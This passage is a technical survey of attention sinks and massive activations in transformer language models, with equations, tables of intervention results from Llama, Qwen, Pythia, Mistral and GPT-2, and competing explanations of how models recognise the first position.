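The second test removes several thousand times as many weights as the first but does much less damage. *House of Cards* concludes that pretraining focuses mainly on the massive weights, but a narrower reading seems safer because both tests concern one early layer. Other layers can apparently make up for most of what that layer's remaining rows do, while nothing else in the network supplies the large constant. The Llama models are also unusually sensitive. Mixtral splits each feed-forward block into eight alternatives called experts, and when the researchers zeroed the top 50 massive weights of the active expert, the model declined considerably but did not break down completely.

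### What normalisation does to the large values

No attention head ever reads a value of 2,000 directly, because RMSNorm rescales the residual stream first. Suppose a token has $d = 4096$ channels, of which two hold 2,000 and 1,000 and the other 4,094 hold 1. Leaving the learned scales aside, RMSNorm divides every entry by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2000^2 + 1000^2 + 4094}{4096}} \approx 35$$

The two large entries become about 57 and 29, and the rest become 0.03. The table compares this token with an ordinary token and with a period token whose large values are smaller but have the same ratio.

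| Token | Before RMSNorm | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 2000, 1000, rest 1 | 57.2, 28.6, rest 0.03 |
| Period | 800, 400, rest 1 | 57.1, 28.5, rest 0.07 |
| Ordinary token | 1, 1, rest 1 | 1, 1, rest 1 |

No entry can exceed $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, so the head never receives extreme numbers. The vectors for the first token and the period also come out almost identical, because whatever distinguished them was in the other 4,094 channels, which now make up less than 1% of either vector's squared length. Sun and colleagues confirmed this in Llama 2 7B. The tokens that receive massive activations had different vectors before the injecting block, but afterwards the cosine similarity between those vectors approached 1, meaning they pointed in almost the same direction.

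A key is a linear function of the normalised vector. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the columns of a head's key matrix that belong to the two massive channels, the key of the first token is

$$k \approx 57.2\,w_A + 28.6\,w_B$$

The period and any other token with massive activations have nearly the same key before rotary encodings rotate it by position. Since $w_A$ and $w_B$ are fixed after training, each head's key for these tokens is effectively the same whatever the text.

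Whether a head uses this key for a sink depends on its queries. Sun and colleagues propose that in a sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the constant key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. In other heads, the constant key has no such advantage, and attention depends on content. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the queries and keys in one head of each kind. t-SNE doesn't preserve distances reliably, so the map illustrates the idea more than it tests it. The scarcity of sinks in narrow heads is better evidence, because a head with only 8 entries per key has little room to separate the constant key from the others.

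The constant key can receive most of the attention without a high score. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* reports that in LLaMA2-7B, scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative, while scores for keys with massive activations are slightly positive. If 1,000 ordinary keys score −7 and the constant key scores 1, the softmax gives the constant key 75% of the attention.

### Whether massive activations cause sinks

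The account so far suggests that a feed-forward block produces massive activations, normalisation turns them into a constant key, and heads attend to that key. The order in which massive activations and sinks appear mostly fits this causal chain. In LLaMA2-7B, the large values appear in the output of layer 2, and attention concentrates on the same tokens from layer 3 onwards. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compares the layer where the BOS token's residual stream jumps most with the layer where attention to that token jumps most. The massive activations came two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. Shi and colleagues argue on similar grounds that sinks are a consequence of massive activations.

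However, when a sink and massive activations first appear in the same layer, the massive activations did not necessarily cause the sink, because the attention block runs before the feed-forward block. Shi and colleagues observe a sink in the onset layer of Qwen3-4B and acknowledge that the layer's feed-forward block can't have caused it. They attribute it to a direction that earlier layers had already built up. Llama seems to be similar. According to Peng and colleagues' figures, the sink at position 0 is almost complete in the second layer of Llama 3.1-8B. In Llama-3-8B, the second layer's feed-forward block produces the massive activations, after that layer's attention heads have run. If the two models match in this respect, strong sinks exist slightly before the massive activations do.

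Interventions on trained models show that attention sinks depend partly on massive activations. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), a single input channel of the injecting block in LLaMA-3.2-1B switches the massive activations on or off. The first token normally has a value of 8.81 in that channel and receives 89% of the attention in the next layer. Lowering the value to −7.5 or less made the massive activations disappear and reduced the first token's share of attention to about 46%, which is still far more than an even split would give in all but very short texts.

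Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, object to experiments that overwrite massive activations in a trained model. Overwriting one changes both the length and the direction of the residual stream vector, and a head receives the direction after normalisation. A trained head has also adapted to the vector it usually gets, so if it fails when that vector changes, this doesn't show that a model trained under other conditions would need massive activations to form a sink.

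Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by training new models that differed only in their normalisation. Their sink rate uses the usual threshold of 0.3 on 64 tokens, but it counts a head if any position in the first half of the text passes that threshold.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
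| Sandwich with query-key normalisation | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sandwich normalisation adds a second RMSNorm at the output of each block, which limits how much a single block can add to the residual stream. The next variant also applies the pre-attention normalisation only to queries and keys. DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that squashes each entry separately, so a large entry can no longer shrink the others. This removes the mechanism behind the constant key, yet the DynamicTanh model had the highest sink rate of the four. Its heads still used the first token as a fixed reference, so they must have distinguished it from other tokens in some other way.

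Sinks can therefore form when the largest activations are far below their usual size, and the models' perplexity is no worse. The massive activations may not have disappeared entirely, though, because the values of 520 and 153 still exceed the threshold of 100 from the 2024 definition. Only the variant with query-key normalisation falls below it.

Other settings in the same series moved the sink rate and the largest value in opposite directions. Training on twice as many tokens raised the sink rate but lowered the largest value to 1,848. Switching off weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, raised the largest value to 12,275 but lowered the sink rate to 33.8%. Normalisation explains why larger values bring no benefit. In the example with values of 2,000 and 1,000, making both ten times larger would leave the normalised entries at about 57 and 29.

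A model trained to predict only tokens at positions 1,024 to 5,120 had the largest value in the series, 42,365, but its sink rate was only 8.0%. Massive activations therefore don't seem to be sufficient for sinks either. This is weaker evidence than the normalisation experiments, because the researchers measured sinks on 64-token texts, and this model was never trained to predict tokens that early in a text.

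Smaller experiments also show that massive activations and sinks can vary independently. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a model in which each layer could draw selectively on earlier layers instead of receiving their plain sum. The average largest activation dropped from 97.9 to 38.9, while the share of attention going to the sink rose slightly, from 0.183 to 0.202. However, even 97.9 is too small to count as massive by the usual definition.

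### What the large values might be for

If sinks don't require massive activations, it is unclear why ordinary training produces these activations so consistently. One possible explanation is that the residual stream is overloaded, since it holds both working memory and the answer that the model reads out at the end. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested this by splitting the residual stream into a scratch stream, which blocks may overwrite, and a protected stream for the answer. Models with 160 million and 290 million parameters still developed massive activations at the first token in the protected stream, so overload doesn't explain them. Vemula takes this as a sign that they have a function. They could be useful in that architecture but unnecessary in others, as the sandwich models suggest.

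*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes GPT-2 experiments that suggest massive activations serve a function in attention. A model with an extra learned key and value in every head, belonging to no token, performed as well as a standard one and developed no massive activations. A model with an extra token at the start of the text still developed them. Massive activations apparently develop because heads need a constant key, and they may be one way of building it from the residual stream when the heads don't already have one. The experiments used only a small GPT-2 model.

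Chen and Yao offer a different explanation, based on how the network learns. Training computes gradients, which indicate how the loss would change if a given number changed, and passes them backwards through the network. The gradient for the value vector at position 0 is

$$\nabla_{v_0}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} \alpha_{t0}\, g_t$$

where $\alpha_{t0}$ is the attention from position $t$ to position 0, and $g_t$ is the gradient that reaches the head's weighted average at position $t$. If 1,000 queries each give position 0 a weight of 0.9, these weights total 900, while the average position has a total of 1. The individual gradients partly cancel, but whatever they have in common adds up. Chen and Yao call this concentration a gradient sink. In models with about 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters they measured a sharp peak at the first token in the gradients of values and a smaller one in those of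 keys. The query gradient there was exactly zero, since self-only attention gives a weight of 1 whatever the query is.

Massive activations would reduce this pressure. RMSNorm shrinks the gradient passing back through it roughly in proportion to the size of its input vector. The token with values of 2,000 and 1,000 has a root mean square of 35, so it passes on about one thirty-fifth of the gradient that a token with a root mean square of 1 would. Chen and Yao found an almost exact inverse relation in their models. In their account, the sink comes first and the large values develop in response.

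They tested the idea with a modification called V-scale, which shrinks short value vectors and leaves long ones almost unchanged:

$$\hat{v} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\,v$$

The factor is 0.9 when the squared length of $v$ is nine times the constant $C$, and 0.1 when it is a ninth of $C$. Sink tokens tend to have short value vectors, so V-scale mostly affects these tokens and weakens the gradients that flow back through them. Models trained with V-scale still had sinks, which were slightly stronger in several layers. At the first token, the residual stream and the output of the feed-forward blocks were clearly smaller than in the baseline. Validation loss was slightly lower.

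This supports the claim that sinks can create pressure towards large activations, but it doesn't show that the gradient is the reason. V-scale also changes the forward pass, because less of the sink's value vector reaches the other positions. Chen and Yao consider that change minor because the vectors were already short. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, offers a theory in which the change matters more. In this theory, sinks limit how much ordinary tokens mix with one another, while massive activations limit how much the sink token mixes with the rest. The second part is plausible because, after normalisation, massive activations leave almost nothing of the sink token's own content for a head to pass on.

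The same work reports that the sinks came back after an intervention that removed the massive activations entirely and also deleted the sink token's value vector. If massive activations serve to keep the sink's content out of other positions, they become unnecessary when anything else suppresses that content, as V-scale does. The V-scale results therefore fit both explanations. A decisive test would have to weaken the gradient without changing the forward pass.

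*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gated attention in Pythia-410M cut the measure of gradient concentration at the first token from 25.40 to 5.67 and the measure of attention from 0.084 to 0.013. Massive activations also shrank. Because all three fell together, this result can't show which of them drives the others either.

### Spikes before each full-attention layer

Recent hybrid models such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear offer another way to study the link between massive activations and attention sinks. They combine many layers of linear attention with occasional layers of full (standard softmax) attention. Linear attention keeps a running state of fixed size instead of comparing each token with every earlier one, so long texts take less compute to process. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied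 where massive activations appear in these models.

In a standard transformer, massive activations rise once and stay high until the end. In hybrids with one full-attention layer in every twelve, they rise just before each full-attention layer and then fall. The researchers tested five types of linear attention at two model sizes on 500 texts. Within a run of linear layers, the main sink token reached its largest value at the last layer before full attention in at least 99.4% of cases. In one example, layer 11 writes the large value, the token acts as a sink in the full attention of layer 12, and layer 12 then adds a value of opposite sign that cancels most of it.

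With more full-attention layers, the spikes merge into a plateau. In one type of hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters, Su and colleagues measured the values between two spikes as a percentage of the smaller spike. The average was 18.4% when one layer in twelve used full attention, 26.6% with one in six and 77.8% with one in three. The plateau in standard transformers, where every layer uses full attention, appears to be the end of this progression. The same pattern of spikes and plateaus appeared in 12 public models with 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters.

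They also trained hybrids with a single full-attention layer at an early, middle or late depth. The spike moved with that layer, so it isn't tied to a particular depth. This is stronger evidence linking massive activations to softmax attention than their timing in standard transformers, but it doesn't show which explanation of their purpose is correct. A head that needs a constant key needs it at the input to full attention. A gradient sink also arises in full attention, and the normalisation that could damp it is at the same input.

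The spikes matter for performance. Su and colleagues set the four largest entries of the first token to zero before each full-attention layer in six trained hybrid models, and average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.63% to 29.43%. Accuracy on common-sense questions about everyday objects fell only from 70.13% to 66.78%, but accuracy on the hardest test of finding a fact in a long text fell from 36.93% to 4.27%. When they set four random entries to zero instead in two of the models, performance stayed close to normal.

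Some of the damage could come from normalisation, since deleting the largest entries makes all the others larger after RMSNorm. But substantial losses remained when the researchers deleted the spikes and kept RMSNorm's divisor at its original value. The full-attention layers must therefore use the values in the spike channels, which is consistent with their heads building a constant key from those values.

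## How a transformer recognises the first position

A feed-forward block can give the first token massive activations only if the vector it receives there already differs from the vectors at other positions. In a model with rotary encodings, the embeddings don't provide that difference, and normalisation and feed-forward blocks apply the same function at every position. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, conclude by elimination that the difference must arise in the attention blocks, where the causal mask lets position 0 attend only to itself.

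### A closed system at position 0

Under self-only attention, each head returns the token's own value vector. If $W_V^{(k)}$ and $W_O^{(k)}$ are the value and output matrices of head $k$, the whole attention block of layer $\ell$ reduces to one fixed matrix:

$$A_\ell = \sum_k W_O^{(k)} W_V^{(k)}$$

The residual stream at position 0 then follows this update rule, where $a$ is its state between the two blocks:

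$$a = h_0^{(\ell)} + A_\ell\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(h_0^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_0^{(\ell+1)} = a + \mathrm{FFN}_\ell\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(a)\big)$$

No term comes from another position, so the token at position 0 determines its own state at every layer. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) call this a closed dynamical system in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* Their version of the rule leaves out normalisation and the $a$ that the feed-forward block's output is added to.

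When Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B processed eight prompts that all started with the BOS token, the vectors at position 0 were identical across prompts at every layer checked, while those at position 1 varied. In the Llama model, the length of the vector at position 0 grew from 1.13 at the embedding to 19.9 after layer 0 and 594 by layer 5, about 14 times the typical length at later positions.

If a token in the middle of a text attended only to itself in every layer, it would pass through the same states as it would at position 0, because the same matrices would act on the same embedding.

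### Forcing self-only attention at other positions

*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* reports this experiment in five models, on 64-token texts without a BOS token. The researchers set the sixteenth token's attention to itself to 1 in every head and layer, and left all other tokens' attention unchanged. In a separate test, they gave the first token's key a random rotary index, as if it were somewhere else in the text. The table shows sink rates at the usual threshold of 0.3.

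| Model | 16th token, normal | 16th token, self-only attention | 1st token, normal | 1st token, random rotary index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.73% | 83.97% | 93.05% | 92.73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.12% | 74.24% | 92.18% | 91.33% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00% | 50.85% | 81.73% | 79.31% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.00% | 47.03% | 73.37% | 75.47% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.73% | 15.09% | 3.43% | 15.25% |

Self-only attention turned an ordinary token into a strong sink in four of the five models. Changing the rotary index had little effect in those four, so their heads don't find the first token by its index. The researchers changed only the first token's key, which leaves open whether the rotation of queries also matters. They got similar results when they forced self-only attention on the 8th or 32nd token. Li and colleagues had already used the same method to produce a sink at position 10 in Llama-2-7B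 and Llama-3-8B.

Part of this result follows from the update rule. Any token that develops massive activations at position 0 must also develop them in the sixteenth place if it attends only to itself throughout. The rule doesn't guarantee that later queries will attend to the sixteenth token, because its key has a different rotation and competes with the first token's key. This competition is visible at a stricter threshold of 0.5, since two positions can't both receive more than half of the attention. In Llama-3.2-3B, only 1.2% of heads passed this threshold for the sixteenth token, and the first token's rate dropped from 81% to 42%.

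Restricting the intervention to a few layers is more informative, because the token resumes normal attention afterwards and the update rule no longer determines the outcome. Self-only attention in the first three layers produced 90% to 93% of the full effect in all five models. In three middle or three late layers, it had practically no effect. A token therefore becomes a sink because of what happens to it in the early layers, and attending to the context later doesn't undo this. The models differ in which early layer matters most. Intervening in the first layer alone gave a rate of 44% in Pythia-1B but 2.4% in Llama-2-7B.

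Without a BOS token, Mistral has almost no sink at position 0 to reproduce, which makes its weak result less of a problem. Peng and colleagues measured a drop in the sink from 87.45% to 1.87% when they removed the BOS token. They attribute the drop to windowed attention during training. Most later tokens would be unable to see position 0, so the model would learn to rely on the BOS embedding instead. They didn't train a model to test this explanation.

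### The two-layer circuit in Llama models

Peng and colleagues traced how Llama-3.1-8B turns self-only attention into a sink, and named the responsible parts the P0-Sink Circuit. They describe it as a two-block circuit, but by "block" they mean a whole layer, with both attention and a feed-forward block. It works in four steps:

1. The attention block of layer 0 adds the token's own transformed value vector at position 0. At every other position it adds a mixture.
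2. The feed-forward block of layer 0 starts to respond to this difference.
3. The attention block of layer 1 adds a second unmixed output at position 0.
4. The feed-forward block of layer 1 amplifies the result into a very long vector that points in almost the same direction whatever the token is.

The evidence for the early steps comes from principal component analysis, which projects vectors onto the directions in which they vary most. In these projections, the vectors at position 0 separate from the others before the feed-forward block of layer 1 runs. They already form a cluster inside the feed-forward block of layer 0, but only after the researchers subtract confounding signals such as the output of head 29. The subtraction is exact because heads add their outputs to the residual stream. Still, a cluster in an edited version of the model's state is weaker evidence than a separation in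 the unedited state would be.

Peng and colleagues compared the vectors at position 0 across 1,024 texts without a BOS token. The texts start with many different words, but after two layers the cosine similarity between each vector and their average was close to 1.

Their sink rates show the same timing. The table gives approximate rates for single layers, calculated from the averages in the same way as earlier for Llama 3.1-8B.

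| Model | BOS token | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | yes | 37% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | no | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | yes | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | no | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | yes | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | no | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Without a BOS token, the first two layers have no sink, but nearly every head in layer 2 has one. With a BOS token, the sink is present from the start because heads can respond directly to that token's embedding. This helps answer the earlier question of whether massive activations come before sinks. The strong sink in layer 1, which seems to precede the massive activations, depends on the BOS embedding. The sink that depends only on position begins in layer 2, immediately after the feed-forward block that produces the massive activations in the closely related Llama-3-8B.

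Two layers are not a universal number. In Qwen3-4B the sink becomes prominent only after layer 7, where the massive activations begin.

The circuit also develops slowly in training. Peng and colleagues trained models with about 1 billion parameters, and after 20 billion tokens the sink rate was 36% with a BOS token and 10% without one. After 100 billion tokens it was 77% with a BOS token and 80% without. Their explanation is that the model must also predict the next token at position 0. With a BOS token, the model learns this prediction quickly because it is the same for every text. Without one, the prediction depends on the first word, so position 0 has to preserve the word's identity while the sink circuit suppresses it.

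To test this explanation, they removed the prediction at the BOS token from the training objective, which should have made the sink form more easily. The sink rate rose in one of four settings, from 33% to 57%, but fell in the other three, in one case from 86% to 72%. In at least one of these models the sink formed only at layer 6, which lowers a sink rate averaged over all layers.

Peng and colleagues also tried marking position 0 directly, so that the model didn't need the circuit to identify it. They reserved a few channels of the residual stream for position 0. At every layer, they set all its other channels to zero, and set the reserved channels to zero at all other positions. With 32 of 2,048 channels reserved, the sink rate after 100 billion training tokens was about 92%, compared with 86% in the ordinary model, and average accuracy on six tasks was about the same. In the shorter training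 runs, the vectors at position 0 were much smaller than usual. Large activations therefore seem to be one way of separating position 0 from the rest, and a model doesn't need them when the separation is built in.

### Why averaging leaves a trace

Forcing tokens to attend only to themselves shows that mixing information across tokens matters. A feed-forward block receives one vector at a time and has no access to the attention weights, so mixing must change that vector in some recognisable way. Peng and colleagues propose a simplified model of this change.

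Suppose every value vector has length 1 and leans towards a common direction $u$. This is roughly realistic, because vectors inside language models are far from evenly spread over all directions. If $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between a value vector and $u$, then

$$v_i = \alpha u + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\; s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the part specific to token $i$. It has length 1, is perpendicular to $u$ and points in a random direction, independently for each token. The value vectors thus lie on a cone around $u$. The dot product of a value vector with itself is 1. For two different tokens it is $\alpha^2$ on average, since only the common parts overlap.

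A head with attention weights $p_i$ produces the average $c = \sum_i p_i v_i$. For given weights, its expected squared length is

$$\sum_i p_i^2 + \alpha^2 \sum_{i \neq j} p_i p_j$$

The weights sum to 1, so the second sum equals $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$. Substituting this and averaging over the weights gives

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert c\rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i^2\Big]$$

At position 0 the only attention weight is 1, so the expected squared length is 1. If $\alpha^2 = 0.5$ and a head spreads its attention evenly over 4 tokens, the sum of squared weights is $4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.25$, and the expected squared length is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.625$. With 65 tokens it is about 0.51. Averaging preserves the common part and mostly cancels the parts specific to each token.

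Peng and colleagues measured the length of the attention output in layer 0 of Llama-3.1-8B, without a BOS token. The formula gives squared lengths, so the right-hand column below shows their square roots. These values assume even attention and $\alpha^2 = 0.45$, and are scaled to match the measurement at position 0.

| Position | Measured length | Length in the cone model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
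| 1 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 32 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 64 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The measured lengths fall more slowly than predicted, as expected if real heads concentrate attention on a few tokens. The overall shape of the decline matches the prediction, and the two smaller Llama models show the same decline.

However, length alone is a poor way to identify position 0. The output at position 1 is only 6% shorter than at position 0 in Llama-3.1-8B, and only 1% shorter in Llama-3.2-1B, yet only position 0 becomes the main sink. In the cone model, averaging leaves the component along $u$ at $\alpha$ and shrinks the rest, so mixed outputs point closer to $u$ than unmixed ones. With $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, the cosine with $u$ is 0.71 at position 0 and 0.89 for an even average over 4 tokens. Peng and colleagues describe the output at position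 0 as more consistent across texts than later outputs, but their model predicts the opposite. The model explains why the output at position 0 is longer, but not how a feed-forward block identifies that position.

### The variance account

Li and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of variance. They fed Llama-2-7B sequences of random tokens and, just before the layer where the sink appears, measured how much each channel of the attention output varied across sequences. The variation was greatest at position 0 and dropped sharply afterwards. In the cone model this variance is $(1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$, the second term of the formula above, so the two accounts use the same mathematics.

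A single vector has no variance across sequences, but it does have a distance from the average vector. Li and colleagues increased this distance for the token at position 10. With $o$ as the attention output there and $\mu$ as the average value vector, they replaced $o$ by

$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o - \mu)$$

Moving the output away from the average by increasing $\lambda$ turned the token into a sink, but multiplying the whole output by $\lambda$ did not. Only the first change affects the output's direction, so direction appears to matter more than length.

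The intervention was much stronger than the natural effect, at least in Llama-3-8B. Li and colleagues used $\lambda = 30$ there, while the cone model implies that, under even attention over 11 tokens, a factor of $\sqrt{11} \approx 3.3$ would be enough to restore the part that averaging removes. The experiment shows that a large push away from the average can create a sink, but it doesn't quite show that the ordinary difference does.

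Li and colleagues then followed the signal through the next feed-forward block, and their results show how the quadratic amplifier works in a single hidden unit. Unit 7890 has exceptionally large input weights and responds strongly to the first token but barely to later ones. Its output weights are near zero for most channels and large for a few, including channel 2533, one of the two massive channels of LLaMA2-7B.

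A further test used models with 152 million parameters, trained with each head's output rescaled to a standard length after averaging. The sink largely disappeared, and loss on unseen text fell slightly, from 2.78 to 2.74 on average over four runs. This fits the variance account, but rescaling also stops a head from keeping its output small. If sinks exist to let heads do that, sinks would serve no purpose after rescaling, even if the network could still recognise the first position.

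### Texts made of repeated tokens

Repeated tokens can help show whether a model recognises the first position because that token attends only to itself or because its attention output doesn't mix different value vectors. In a text that repeats only the word "home", every token has the same value vector in the first layer. Averaging these vectors gives that same vector, so every position gets an unmixed output however a head distributes its attention.

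*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* reports that Llama-3.2-3B has massive activations at every position in texts made of repeated tokens. The mechanism that normally produces a massive activation at one token here acts on every token, which is why Gu and colleagues found no sink in such texts.

The researchers then replaced one of the repeated tokens with a different word. In "home home cat home home", the first two tokens still receive unmixed outputs, and every token from "cat" onwards receives a mixture. Massive activations and sinks appeared at the tokens before "cat" and subsided after it. The table shows the first token's sink rate in 64-token texts, by the position of the different word.

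| Model | No different word | 1st place | 2nd place | 3rd place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 77.5% | 79.6% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 77.4% | 80.4% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 54.8% | 54.0% | 41.8% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0% | 15.5% | 15.7% | 7.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

The lower rates in the last column are expected, because two unmixed tokens now share the attention. At a threshold of 0.5, the rate for Llama-3.2-3B is 1.8% in that column, compared with 66.7% when the different word is in second place.

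Pythia is harder to explain. The first token still attends only to itself in these texts, and in ordinary text without a BOS token it is a sink in 73% of Pythia's heads. One possible reason is that the repeated tokens after the different word are nearly unmixed. If a head spreads its attention evenly over one "cat" and 49 copies of "home", 98% of its output comes from "home". A model that treats a token as ordinary only if its attention output is clearly mixed would then treat most of the text like the first token. This fits the researchers' observation that the different word and the token after it receive visibly less attention than the repeated ones, but they do not establish the cause.

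Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this argument in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. They consider a network with bounded queries and keys, and an input with a fixed opening followed by $n$ copies of one token. As $n$ grows, the opening's share of the attention shrinks towards zero, and the vector at the last copy converges to the vector that the token would have if it stood alone. The number of repetitions needed to induce a sink was 450 in the first LLaMA model, 1,000 in LLaMA-2 and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B.

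They also found a mechanism in LLaMA-2 that distinguishes position 0 from position 1 much better than length does. In the first attention layer, a token's query is nearly perpendicular to its own key, so heads prefer to attend to any token other than the current one. Suppose a head gives other tokens a score of 4 and the current token a score of 0. At position 1 the token then gives itself a weight of

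$$\frac{e^0}{e^0 + e^4} \approx 0.02$$

and the head returns almost purely the value of the token at position 0. At position 0 no other token is available, so the head returns the token's own value. Both outputs are close to a single value vector, which means that they have about the same length, but only position 0 receives its own. Every position except the first is marked by foreign content, even the second.

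The same preference explains the confusion over repeated tokens. When all the other tokens are copies, a head that favours different tokens still receives only the same value. Yona and colleagues conclude that the layer detects text containing only one distinct token, rather than the first position as such.

After this layer, one unit in the next feed-forward block perfectly separates first tokens from all others. Units 7890 and 10411 in the following layer then produce most of the vector's length, and setting them to zero greatly reduced that length for both the BOS token and repeated tokens. Li and colleagues also found unit 7890, starting from the variance of attention outputs. Yona and colleagues found comparable units in the other models they examined, but they found the preference for other tokens only in LLaMA-2. Llama-3 and Mistral must therefore recognise the first position in some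 other way, even if their feed-forward blocks amplify it similarly. The account is also incomplete for LLaMA-2, because some words failed to produce sinks in that model however often they were repeated.

### A missing signal in Qwen3-8B

Preliminary experiments on Qwen3-8B are consistent with most of this but cast doubt on one point. Nearly every token in the vocabulary received about the same share of attention when placed first, 0.56 on average. Changing the rotary indices had no effect. Blocking the token at position 1, 4 or 8 from attending to earlier tokens in the first two layers made later tokens attend to it about as much as to the first token.

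However, they could not find the signal itself. They detected no significant change in the first token's activations from self-only attention, and no single channel stood out before the massive activations appeared. The feed-forward block of the seventh layer produces the massive activations in two of 4,096 channels, which matches the location that Sun and colleagues report. Several layers therefore lie between the cause and its first obvious effect.

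This counts against any account in which the first token is conspicuous from the start, but it doesn't rule out a signal spread thinly over many channels. A shift of 0.05 in each of 4,096 channels would be too small to notice in any one of them, but together the shifts form a vector of length 3.2, and a feed-forward unit whose weights match the pattern would respond to their sum. Finding such a signal requires comparing directions across all channels, as Peng and colleagues did in Llama. It is still unknown whether the early layers of Qwen3-8B contain a similar direction.

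### A different route in GPT-2

GPT-2 adds a learned positional embedding to each token before the first layer, so it can identify the first position without relying on the causal mask. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces how the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, uses this embedding to create a sink.

GPT-2 also adds a learned constant, or bias, to every query and key. Leaving out the scaling, the score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ is

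$$(W_Q x_i + b_Q)\cdot(W_K x_j + b_K)$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the normalised vectors at the two positions. Multiplying this out gives four terms. The two that contain $b_K$ are the same for every key, so the softmax cancels them. Of the other two, $W_Q x_i \cdot W_K x_j$ compares the contents of the two positions, and

$$\Delta_j = b_Q \cdot W_K x_j$$

depends only on the key's position. A large $\Delta_0$ raises the score of position 0 by the same amount for every query, whatever the query contains.

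The transformed positional embedding, the key weights and the query bias together make $\Delta_0$ large. The first feed-forward block transforms the positional embedding of position 0 into a vector with very large values in channels 138, 378 and 447. In most later layers, the key weights for the same channels align with the query bias. The product of the three is large and positive at position 0, while at other positions the transformed embedding gives keys that point away from the query bias.

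To test this, the researchers took 300 texts of 40 tokens each from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code. They measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each text to position 0, over all heads in layers 4 to 11.

| Intervention | Attention to position 0 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| Second positional embedding placed at position 0 | 0.017 |
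| Transformed positional signals of positions 0 and 1 swapped | 0.035 |
| Token embedding at position 0 set to zero | 0.561 |
| All feed-forward blocks skipped | 0.283 |
| All positional embeddings removed | 0.099 |
| Key weights for the three large channels set to zero | 0.367 |
| Key weights for three random channels set to zero | 0.563 |

Replacing the positional embedding of position 0 or swapping the transformed signals removes the sink completely, measured against the share of about 0.034 that uniform attention would give position 0 in this test. Deleting the word itself changes almost nothing. Ran-Milo and colleagues swapped the transformed signals in the output of the first feed-forward block. When they instead swapped the directions of the raw embeddings in that output, attention to position 0 stayed at 0.557. GPT-2 thus recognises the first position by its positional embedding,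 but only after the feed-forward block has transformed it.

Part of the sink comes from other sources. Removing the query biases leaves nearly half of the sink's attention, and removing the key weights for the large channels leaves about two thirds. Even without positional embeddings, position 0 still gets three times the attention it would get from an even split. The causal mask may provide a weak signal in GPT-2 too, although the researchers did not test for this.

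### One behaviour, several circuits

Llama and GPT-2 both develop massive activations at position 0 and a key there that most queries attend to. Gu and colleagues found that such a key is unusually short and receives high attention because its angle to the queries is small. GPT-2 starts from a positional embedding and relies on a query bias. Llama models have neither, so they start from the effect of self-only attention, and their queries must align with the constant key without a bias. Qwen2-7B and Pythia-1B have both rotary encodings and query biases, so they could in principle start from self-only attention and also use a query bias.

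Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that, for each component of the GPT-2 circuit, some model forms sinks without it. Other researchers have found sinks in models without query biases, without feed-forward blocks and without any positional encoding. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no universal circuit exists and that training produces sinks using whatever components are available in the architecture. They also suggest that sinks reflect a computational necessity. That seems too strong as a general claim, since models with gated attention have almost no sinks and perform at least as well. It is more plausible for models that use softmax attention and have no other way to reduce a head's output.

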